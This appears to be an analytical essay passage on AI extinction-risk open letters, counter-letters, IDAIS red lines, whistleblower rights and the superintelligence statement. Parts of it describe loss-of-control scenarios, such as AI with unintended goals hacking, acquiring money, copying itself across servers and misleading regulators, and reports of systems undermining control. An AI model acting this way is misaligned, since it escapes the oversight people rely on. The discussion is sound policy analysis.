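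Newspapers, legislatures and foundations have to choose among risks because front pages, hearings and budgets are limited. An editor could drop a story about biased hiring software to make room for one about extinction, even if every reader still cared about the bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, also distinguishes individuals from institutions. It treats the experiments as evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract individuals, but leaves open how the warnings affect regulators' attention, funding and public agendas. In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks did not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

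The evidence on institutions consists only of scattered examples. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew while extinction was in the news, and that ethics organisations kept their funding. They concede that Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 emphasised existential risk. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

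These examples show that governments kept working on present harms, but not whether they would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Testing that would require comparing news coverage, hearings and grants before and after the warnings, while accounting for ChatGPT, which raised interest in everything to do with AI. The claim that the warnings distracted the public is therefore weak, and whether they distracted institutions remains untested.

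Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings have not mobilised the public for long and that people worry more about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people campaigning to prevent extinction have more reason to regret the framing than people campaigning against AI's present harms do.

The editors also feared an arms race. Sam Altman, at least, put more emphasis on a race as he spoke less about danger. In May 2025 he told senators that an American-led version of AI had to prevail over an authoritarian one. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, noted that he hardly mentioned AI safety, which he had brought up dozens of times in 2023.

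### Regulatory capture and hype

Extinction warnings might benefit AI companies by advertising how powerful their products are and by creating fear that can lead to regulatory capture. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives to a man shouting "hold me back!" before a fight, though he also told Popular Science that most of them meant well.

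Ng made the accusation of capture in October 2023, saying that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Yann LeCun agreed, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), and warned that a few companies would end up controlling AI. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal and a former Google researcher, called belief in the danger a "quasi-religious ideology" that Big Tech was using to promote its products.

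The charge of regulatory capture concerns what executives asked for elsewhere, since the extinction statement itself proposes no regulation. The main example is the licensing of powerful models, which Altman had recommended to the Senate two weeks before the statement. A licence requirement could well have protected OpenAI, because applying for one costs a start-up or a group of volunteers relatively more. Lazar and colleagues had this kind of proposal in mind when they wrote that the industry's interventions "would further cement their power".

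OpenAI's conduct does not fit the charge that it sought regulatory capture, because it stopped asking for licensing and mostly worked to avoid rules. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported documents showing that the company had lobbied to weaken the AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* pointed out that a licensing agency was Altman's "number one" recommendation in 2023, but by May 2025 he was telling the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

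This record counts against the simple capture theory, but it doesn't reflect very well on Altman either. He may have changed his mind about the danger or about licences. He may also have supported regulation when it was popular and distant, and opposed it when it came close. Fast Company reported that Whittaker suspected he liked rules that addressed theoretical risks and that Congress was in no position to pass, and disliked rules that could bind his company soon. The later record fits her explanation better than Ng's.

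Anthropic is a harder case because it has continued to ask for regulation. Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (New York Post, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had given $40 million to Public First Action, a political fund that supports AI rules, while a fund linked to OpenAI campaigned on the other side. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told the Post that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), the columnist Timothy Carney went further and called the big companies the father of the regulations.

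Sincere and cynical companies might both lobby for rules, so the details matter more than the fact of lobbying. Rules that apply only to the largest developers do little to keep out small ones. In 2026 Massachusetts considered making big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic split from its rivals Google and OpenAI over the proposal, according to the headline of The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

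Anthropic's own draft for a federal law looks more self-interested. It would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also override some state laws and let companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Politico obtained the draft, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises. These terms would mostly protect Anthropic from the government and stricter states and would do little to protect it from start-ups, so "capture" is not quite the right word even here.

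The evidence for hype is weaker. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. Altman also wrote on his blog in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, so he did not invent the fear to sell ChatGPT.

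If warnings of extinction were good for business, we would expect more executives to have issued them. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired that he was not at all worried about human-level AI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, compared the technology to a microwave oven. A young company that needs investors and recruits may gain more from dramatic warnings than an established one, so the theory fits OpenAI better than Microsoft. Even for OpenAI, any benefit seems to have faded. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes lawmakers treating AI leaders as a political liability.

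Many signers had no AI company to protect. Brauner and Chan counted more than 100 professors of AI among them. The Center for AI Safety's list of signers included Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning; the cryptographer Martin Hellman; and academics who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that his departure from Google did not fit the conspiracy theory.

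Hinton's reply counts against the claim that the companies made up the danger. LeCun answered that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to restrict access to AI research. That could be true even if every professor was sincere. But the critics had interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, which released its models openly and would have suffered from limits on open models, and Ng was investing in AI start-ups.

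The signers' motives do not show whether AI is dangerous, because the evidence about how AI systems behave is the same whoever benefits from it. Price recommends that decision-makers disregard attacks on the character of people who give warnings, unless those attacks bear on the credibility of the advice.

Signers' motives matter when someone treats a signature as evidence, because its value as evidence depends on how likely the person would have been to sign without believing the text. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all executives believe in the danger and 80% of those believers sign. If only 10% of the unbelievers sign, 89% of the signatures come from believers. If a commercial motive leads 60% of the unbelievers to sign, that figure falls to 57%, barely above the 50% of all executives who believe.

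Altman's signature therefore adds less than Barto's to the case that the danger is real, though it does not weaken that case. A reader who ignored every company signature would still have the professors' signatures, and would lose mainly what made the statement newsworthy. Motives matter more once a signer proposes a law, because a small change in its wording can be worth a lot of money to a company, and outsiders may not notice the change.

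### Warning and continuing to build

Whittaker told Fast Company that people would know the executives' warnings weren't "just theater" when the signers quit their jobs, unplugged the data centres and acted to stop AI development. A few of them had more power to do this than almost anyone else. She compared their appeal to an American president asking someone to please issue an executive order. Lazar and colleagues wrote that leaders who thought current AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

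Under the second version, someone who expects the danger in ten years can consistently run today's chatbots, but only if they stop in time. Most of the big companies were using the income and experience from those chatbots to build more powerful systems, so this defence justifies selling GPT-4 much better than it justifies racing to replace it.

Executives usually offer a different defence, that no company can stop the race alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five companies are racing and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If one drops out, the other four hire its staff and win its customers, and the chance falls only to 9%. If all five stop, it falls to 1%. Each company would prefer that all five stopped, but one that stops alone gives up its business to reduce the risk by one percentage point. An executive who thinks their company is more careful than its rivals may even believe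 that dropping out would increase the danger.

Much depends on how far the risk falls when one company leaves, which is probably different for the leader. OpenAI's rivals were hurrying in 2023 largely because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If OpenAI had stopped releasing stronger models, some of the pressure on them would have eased, though nobody knows how much. Nearly every competitor can also tell itself that it is the careful one, and some of them must be wrong.

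Even if the race is a sound defence for continuing, it only excuses a company for not stopping on its own, and it is also an argument for laws that bind every company at once. An executive who signs the warning, cites the race as a reason to continue and then lobbies against such laws has rejected the solution to the problem they cite. Altman's 2025 testimony is hard to defend on this point, unless he had come to think the risk much smaller or feared that a law would bind only American companies. The second concern would be a reason for a treaty, and he had himself proposed an international agency in May 2023.

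Companies also had options between carrying on and closing down. A company could have publicly promised to stop at a given level of capability if its main rivals made the same promise and let outsiders check. It would have lost little if they refused. Competition law is an obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to hold back a product can be illegal. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed an exemption for AI companies in July 2026, but it was for sharing information about threats, which is much less than agreeing to slow down. A company can limit its own work without an exemption, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it paused some of its training.

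The charge of inconsistency applies least to the researchers. Lazar and colleagues thought that those who feared current systems should stop trying to make them safe and call for their elimination. But a safety researcher who resigns does not stop the company, and may leave it with less careful staff. Resigning could prove that a signer was sincere, but it could not satisfy critics who objected to the warning itself. After Hinton resigned, Whittaker still told Fast Company that his warnings distracted from more pressing threats.

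## New appeals and counter-letters, mid-2023 to mid-2025

The extinction statement left out how AI might kill people and how to prevent it. Over the next two years, scientists and AI company employees published longer texts in which they asked for specific rules, budgets and rights. People who disagreed with the warnings also began to write open letters and collect signatures.

### Two counter-letters

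BCS, the British Computer Society, started collecting signatures for a reply on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement. It published the letter on 18 July with more than 1,370 names, to "counter 'A.I. doom'", as Fortune reported. In the first of the letter's three sentences, the signatories deny that AI is an existential threat and predict that it will do a great deal of good, provided that people choose well how to develop and use it. In the other two, they ask Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards, backed by a code of conduct, international collaboration and well-funded regulation.

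This letter's signers denied the risk itself without giving a reason, just as the extinction statement's signers had given none for their warning. Someone who feared extinction could accept everything in the letter after its opening clause. BCS chief executive Rashik Parmar said the signers did not believe in a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords", which resembles a film plot more than the routes to extinction that researchers had described.

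The signers BCS highlighted included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the entrepreneur Ken Olisa and several professors of computing and engineering, but nobody from a frontier AI company. Parmar wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage AI. BCS certifies computing professionals, so it could supply the remedy it recommended. That is no worse than an AI company asking for licences, but it is a reason to give both recommendations slightly less weight.

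Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a second counter-letter at the end of October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* eventually gathered 1,821 signatures. Its signers wrote that openness "needs to be a global priority", using the same words, "global priority", that the Center for AI Safety had used for extinction risk.

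They conceded that people can abuse openly available models or deploy them badly, but pointed out that the same is true of proprietary ones. They argued that outside researchers find more problems when they can examine a model, and that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. They called the idea that "tight and proprietary control" is the only protection from society-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

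This statement disputes the remedy rather than the risk, so people with very different views of the risk could sign it. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who dismissed fears of extinction, signed alongside Arvind Narayanan and Amba Kak, who wanted more attention to present harms. Other signers included the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan. Bruce Schneier signed five months after concluding that he should stop signing group statements. Signers from Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face had a commercial interest, since those companies released or hosted open models, but Ressa and most of the academics did not.

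The argument from scrutiny is strong for ordinary software, where anyone who finds a flaw can help fix it. It is weaker for a dangerous AI model, because a company can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The signers did not discuss this difference. They also argued against a view that few people held, that proprietary control was the only way to make AI safe.

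Advocates of openness also became more specific. In a joint letter in March 2024, Mozilla (2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology and others urged the White House and Congress to be very cautious about "whether and how to regulate the publication of open models". Much the same dispute arose again that summer over SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed.

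Some texts that autumn called for action on both current and future harms rather than favoring one. The Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice asked for three US policies to deal with both. *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, from the British Academy, likewise called on governments to address immediate effects and existential risk together.

### A plan from 25 researchers

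Also in October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues released a paper meant to fill in what the extinction statement had left out. *Science* published the final version the following May, just before a second AI summit, held in Seoul. Philip Torr, one of the 25, said in a University of Oxford press release that it was time to move on from "vague proposals". The group also included David Krueger, who had thought of the extinction statement's one-sentence format.

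In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) describe two ways people could lose control of AI. First, training can leave a system with goals its developers did not intend. If such a system is also good at hacking, persuasion and planning, it could gain people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across the world's servers, as computer worms already do. Second, people might hand over control even if no AI schemes to take it, because companies and armies that insist on checking each decision could lose to rivals that let AI act alone. The researchers thought the result could be "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

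"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" based its case for urgency partly on growth rates. Each year, spending on training the most advanced models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. If those rates multiply, the effective resources behind the largest models were growing about tenfold a year. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

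Bengio and his co-authors therefore asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This request was far more precise than "global priority", but a company could meet it nominally by counting research that any company selling AI would fund anyway. Their list of safety research includes, for example, making systems more reliable in unfamiliar situations. The figure for publications doesn't show how far companies were from the target, because it counts papers, not spending.

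Their other main proposal was for companies to make "if-then" commitments, meaning specific safety measures they will take if a model turns out to have a specific dangerous capability. For example, a company could promise that if its model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it will withhold the model until outside experts have approved the safeguards. Anthropic had adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023. They also wanted governments to write laws this way, so that strict requirements take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows.

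Conditional rules avoid much of the disagreement over the pause. Someone who expects no dangerous AI for fifty years can accept them because, on that view, they will impose almost no burden until then. But it is hard to know when a condition has been met. Bengio and colleagues admitted that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, and that an advanced system might behave differently during testing.

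In response, the researchers proposed putting the burden of proof on developers. Like makers of aircraft and medical devices, AI companies would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system keeps risks within acceptable limits. This standard is easier to defend than the pause letter's "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", although someone still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The researchers also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and, if necessary, halt it.

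### Chinese and Western scientists

Four of the 25 worked in China. Two of them, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang, joined Bengio and Stuart Russell in convening the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private meetings that each produced a joint statement.

| Meeting | Date | Signers | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | 19 | Registration and audits of powerful models, and the means to shut down every copy of a dangerous one |
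| Beijing | March 2024 | 24 | Five red lines, enforced through access to world markets |
| Venice | September 2024 | 31 | Emergency plans, safety cases and research on verification |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | 32 | Safety checks by developers, red lines that others can verify, and AI that is safe by design |

The signers at Ditchley warned that AI may pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". IDAIS (2023) called on governments to register models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and anything built from them. This conflicts only partly with the openness statement of the same week, because the threshold would exempt most open models. The Ditchley signers also repeated the demand for a third of research spending. Developers who cannot show that a system is safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop", Russell said in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's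 *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

The Beijing meeting went further by naming things that no AI system should do or be able to do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five:

- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- taking actions that unduly increase its power and influence
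- substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction
- being able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- being able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, so a system could cross them without doing any damage. They are therefore stricter than a ban on bad behaviour, and a regulator could in principle test for a breach before release. But words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave a lot to interpretation. The OpenAI agents that hacked companies in 2026 came close to the line on cyberattacks, and whether they crossed it depends on how much harm counts as serious. A company could also automate much of its AI research without breaking the first rule if people approved the work and took some part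 in it.

To enforce the lines, the signers proposed giving a country access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. They did not explain how to make the United States or China submit to such an audit.

Six months later in Venice, the participants turned to the institutions this would need. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. The signers wanted an international body to coordinate emergency plans. They also wanted funds for methods that would let one state check another's claims without learning its secrets. Futurism found the text strong on measures but vague about the risks.

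In their Shanghai statement of July 2025, the scientists claimed that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes this as a sign of greater urgency, though most of the statement's requests repeated earlier ones. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety company, is not a neutral observer, because its chief executive signed the statement.

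Agreement between Chinese and Western scientists mattered because a standard objection to slowing down was that China would carry on regardless. The meetings showed that some prominent people in China shared the fear, including some with influence over the technology. The head of the AI company Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and two staff members of a state-affiliated institute that advises on AI policy signed in Shanghai. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the scientists also presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm".

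The Beijing signers compared their effort to the scientific contacts of the Cold War, and it does resemble the Pugwash conferences. Its main limitation is that the organisers chose whom to invite, and six people signed all four statements, so the lists are weak evidence of how common these views are among Chinese researchers. Officials can also easily express polite enthusiasm. In a 2026 speech, Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, but experts in DigiChina's *Forum* thought it unclear whether he meant the same thing by this as safety researchers do. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments began an official dialogue on AI that September.

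### Employees and the right to warn

Bengio and his co-authors had also asked regulators to protect whistleblowers. A concrete case emerged in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms on which people left OpenAI. According to her report, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, departing employees had to promise not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives and could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Confidentiality agreements are common in the technology industry, but IT Brew (2024) explained that OpenAI's was unusual because anyone who refused to sign it or broke it stood to lose shares they had already earned.

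Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Gizmodo reported that Vox then obtained company documents containing such terms, signed by Altman and other executives. His signature does not prove that he had read the clause, but in April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its rival Anthropic, stated in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025).

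On 23 May 2024 OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's shares and released most former employees from their agreements not to criticise the company. The release did not cover those whom the company had also agreed not to criticise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

Twelve days later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They described risks ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". They argued that employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, because the companies know far more about their systems than they tell governments. They said ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, since these mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks they feared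 came from legal conduct.

The signers asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that people have already earned.
2. They will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
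4. They will not retaliate against employees who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding because an employee would decide when the other channels had failed, and a company could not easily predict which secrets might be disclosed. The signers accepted that people should first use an adequate internal process, once one existed.

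Eleven of the 13 signers had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Their anonymity fits the letter's claim that employees feared retaliation, but it also meant that readers could not question those four or judge how much they knew. By comparison, about three-quarters of the pacing statement's first-day signers gave their names in 2026. Bengio, Hinton and Russell, who were not employees, endorsed the 2024 letter.

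The journalist Casey Newton was disappointed by how little the group revealed. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), he noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had made only one specific complaint to the New York Times, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied doing so. Newton also thought the letter had "surprisingly little to say" about what safe development would involve.

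His first criticism is fair from the viewpoint of anyone who wanted evidence that OpenAI was reckless. But the request does not depend on such evidence, because a safe way to report problems is useful even if nobody has yet found a serious problem. Confidentiality agreements also remained in force after OpenAI lifted the ban on criticism, so the signers could not simply publish what they knew.

OpenAI met part of the request, though some of the changes came before the letter. It had opened an anonymous hotline in April 2024, and it dropped the exit terms after Vox exposed them. In July, other whistleblowers complained that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from talking to regulators, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reported. In October, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, promising not to retaliate and allowing reports to government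 agencies.

In January 2026, OpenAI expanded its Raising Concerns Policy and made AI safety a separate category of complaint. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that had reviewed the earlier policy, judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new one at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI still doubted that employees could enforce the policy's promises in court or that the people handling complaints were independent of management.

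OpenAI has not accepted the fourth principle. It still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected reports, and cites national security as a reason (OpenAI, 2026). Even so, it had gone further than most of its rivals by January 2026, when Anthropic had published a narrower policy and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none.

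## Calls to prohibit superintelligence, September 2025 to March 2026

In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, turned the Beijing scientists' idea of red lines into a public campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). Its signers urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system or user may cross, and they want the agreement to have "robust enforcement mechanisms".

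The campaign started with more than 200 signers and now has over 300, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed it. The Chinese AI company Z.ai endorsed it as an organisation. The signers warn of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the loss of "meaningful human control", but their text does not mention extinction.

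The scientists in Beijing committed themselves to particular red lines, but the organisers leave that choice to scientists and diplomats. They give only examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons and forbidding systems that copy themselves without permission. Anyone who wants some limit on AI can therefore sign. The hardest part of the negotiation is still to come, because governments that want red lines may disagree about each one.

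The organisers report holding six workshops in five countries within six months and speaking to diplomats from more than twenty countries. The same six dangers came up every time, among them loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction and harm to children. This agreement is mildly encouraging, though people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to have similar worries. The organisers also count supporters generously, listing Pope Francis in their account of what has happened since the launch even though he died five months before it.

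Governments had not reached the agreement by early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline. The November talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples, had produced only a plan to draft an instrument that may not be binding. In their FAQ, the organisers hoped for less that year than the call suggests, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers to start them.

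### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a stronger demand. Its signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be ..." and "strong public buy-in".

The Future of Life Institute began the preamble by saying that "innovative AI tools" may bring health and prosperity, then contrasted these tools with the superintelligence that many leading companies hope to build in the coming decade. In the launch release, Hardin presented the demand as an alternative to slowing down AI. The institute probably wanted to avoid another argument about pausing everything. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, complains that opponents have used the pause letter for years to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as if they all wanted a pause.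 He had refused to sign that letter but signed the new statement.

Press coverage focused on who had signed. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) led with Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon. The first signers included AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Mike Mullen, who was America's top military officer under two presidents, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, also signed, as did the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim.

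Max Tegmark, the institute's president, described these people's differing motives in a debate on Liron Shapira's podcast (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). Mullen saw the overthrow of the American government as a security threat, whether by a superintelligence or a foreign power. Bannon and others worried that workers would lose their economic value and depend on handouts. Religious leaders objected that superintelligence would harm human dignity, and some asked why they should help atheists build a new god.

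In the launch release, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that would "groom our kids" and make money from advertising, and said that this was what big technology companies meant by superintelligence. The preamble uses the word differently, so the breadth of the coalition doesn't show how many of its members expect extinction.

More than 850 public figures had signed the statement at its launch, according to Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*. By that evening the Future of Life Institute reported over 15,000 signatures, and three days later Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) put the number above 30,000. The Center for AI Safety later reported more than 50,000. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015, about four times as many as for the pause letter.

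### Recognising superintelligence in advance

Even supporters disagreed about what they had demanded. A scientist who signed wrote in Asia Times that the statement unequivocally called for a global ban, not a temporary pause. Russell, who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The text can be read as a safety requirement by those who think scientists will learn to control superintelligence, or as a ban by those who think they never will.

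The most detailed criticism came from Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In October 2025, according to Mowshowitz, he called the statement counterproductive and silly, and said any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz found this odd because Krishnan did not expect even human-level AI soon, in which case a ban on superintelligence would stop very little for years.

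Ball later debated Tegmark on Shapira's podcast. He argued that a law against superintelligence would have to define it, and that any definition would also cover useful systems. He gave the example of an AI that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, sped up many sciences, including AI research, and outdone every human at programming and legal reasoning. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 and thought it need not be dangerous, though a statute could easily forbid it. He feared that in practice a government would allow the next model and ban the one after it for being too scary.

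Companies have made "superintelligence" harder to define by using the word in their marketing. Meta, for example, has applied it to its most ambitious models, according to Digital Watch. Two weeks after the statement, Microsoft began pursuing superintelligence with a team under its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. Suleyman promised a superintelligence that would serve humanity. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he said that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might "run away from us". This resembles the statement's first condition, except that Microsoft itself would decide whether the condition had been met.

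Tegmark replied to Ball that the law need not define superintelligence. He repeated his 2023 proposal that AI companies should need approval before a launch, as drug makers do from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The companies would be responsible for the definitions and measurements, and would have to show that they could keep control of the strongest systems.

Ball pointed out that this was a licensing scheme and no longer a ban on superintelligence. He had a point, because the FDA judges drugs that already exist, while the statement would stop companies from developing superintelligence at all. Tegmark mostly talked about what companies should prove before a launch, which doesn't address the old problem of a system that is already dangerous during training.

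Tegmark's other comparison, with nuclear reactors, fits the statement better. He said that before a company may start building a reactor, it must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. But engineers can calculate that risk because they know how the parts behave. Ball observed that aviation regulators check components such as turbine blades against technical standards, rather than asking anyone to prove that a plane will never crash. No comparable standards exist for the parts of a general AI system.

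Tegmark also cited thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that he said had crippled over 100,000 American babies. The FDA refused to approve it at the time, and most of its roughly 10,000 victims were born in other countries, which supports his case for approval in advance much better than his own account does.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to solve the problem by stopping AI development well before superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote the prohibition out as a draft treaty. It uses the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run as its measure:

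| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, which could undermine the limits. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

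The MIRI draft supports much of Ball's worry. If nobody can recognise superintelligence in advance, a cautious ban has to cover a lot of ordinary AI development, despite the assurances in the launch release. Scher and colleagues accept this, arguing that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify giving up the benefits of stronger AI, perhaps for decades. Many of the statement's signers would probably not go that far.

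### Consensus and buy-in

The statement does not specify which scientists must agree, how many of them, or who would ask them. The scientists would also have to agree about a machine that nobody had built. Ball argued that researchers need to build at least large parts of superintelligence in a confined setting to find out whether it is safe, and can't find out by speculating. Under a ban, he argued, only a group with special permission could do this, which would give that group a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

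For this reason Ball considered a conditional prohibition worse than a permanent one. He told the blogger Scott Alexander that he would have kept quiet if the statement had just said "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory, who had assumed that the organisers added the conditions to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have kept quiet. The objection is still serious, because a permanent ban could forbid the research along with the product, while a conditional ban needs somebody to continue the research under rules that the statement doesn't specify.

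The difference depends on how much certainty "consensus" requires. If scientists had to be nearly certain that a superintelligence was safe, the prohibition might never end. Mowshowitz thinks nobody can prove that one is safe and would accept a very low risk. Tegmark suggested that people might build one safely in 20 years. But he also told Ball that he and three students had studied a popular control method, using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, and found that it failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario.

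The second condition is more unusual. Drug regulators ask whether a medicine works and is safe enough, but they do not require the public to like it. Tegmark's comparisons with other industries therefore support only the first condition. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Perhaps none has, but few of those technologies could have killed people who chose not to use them.

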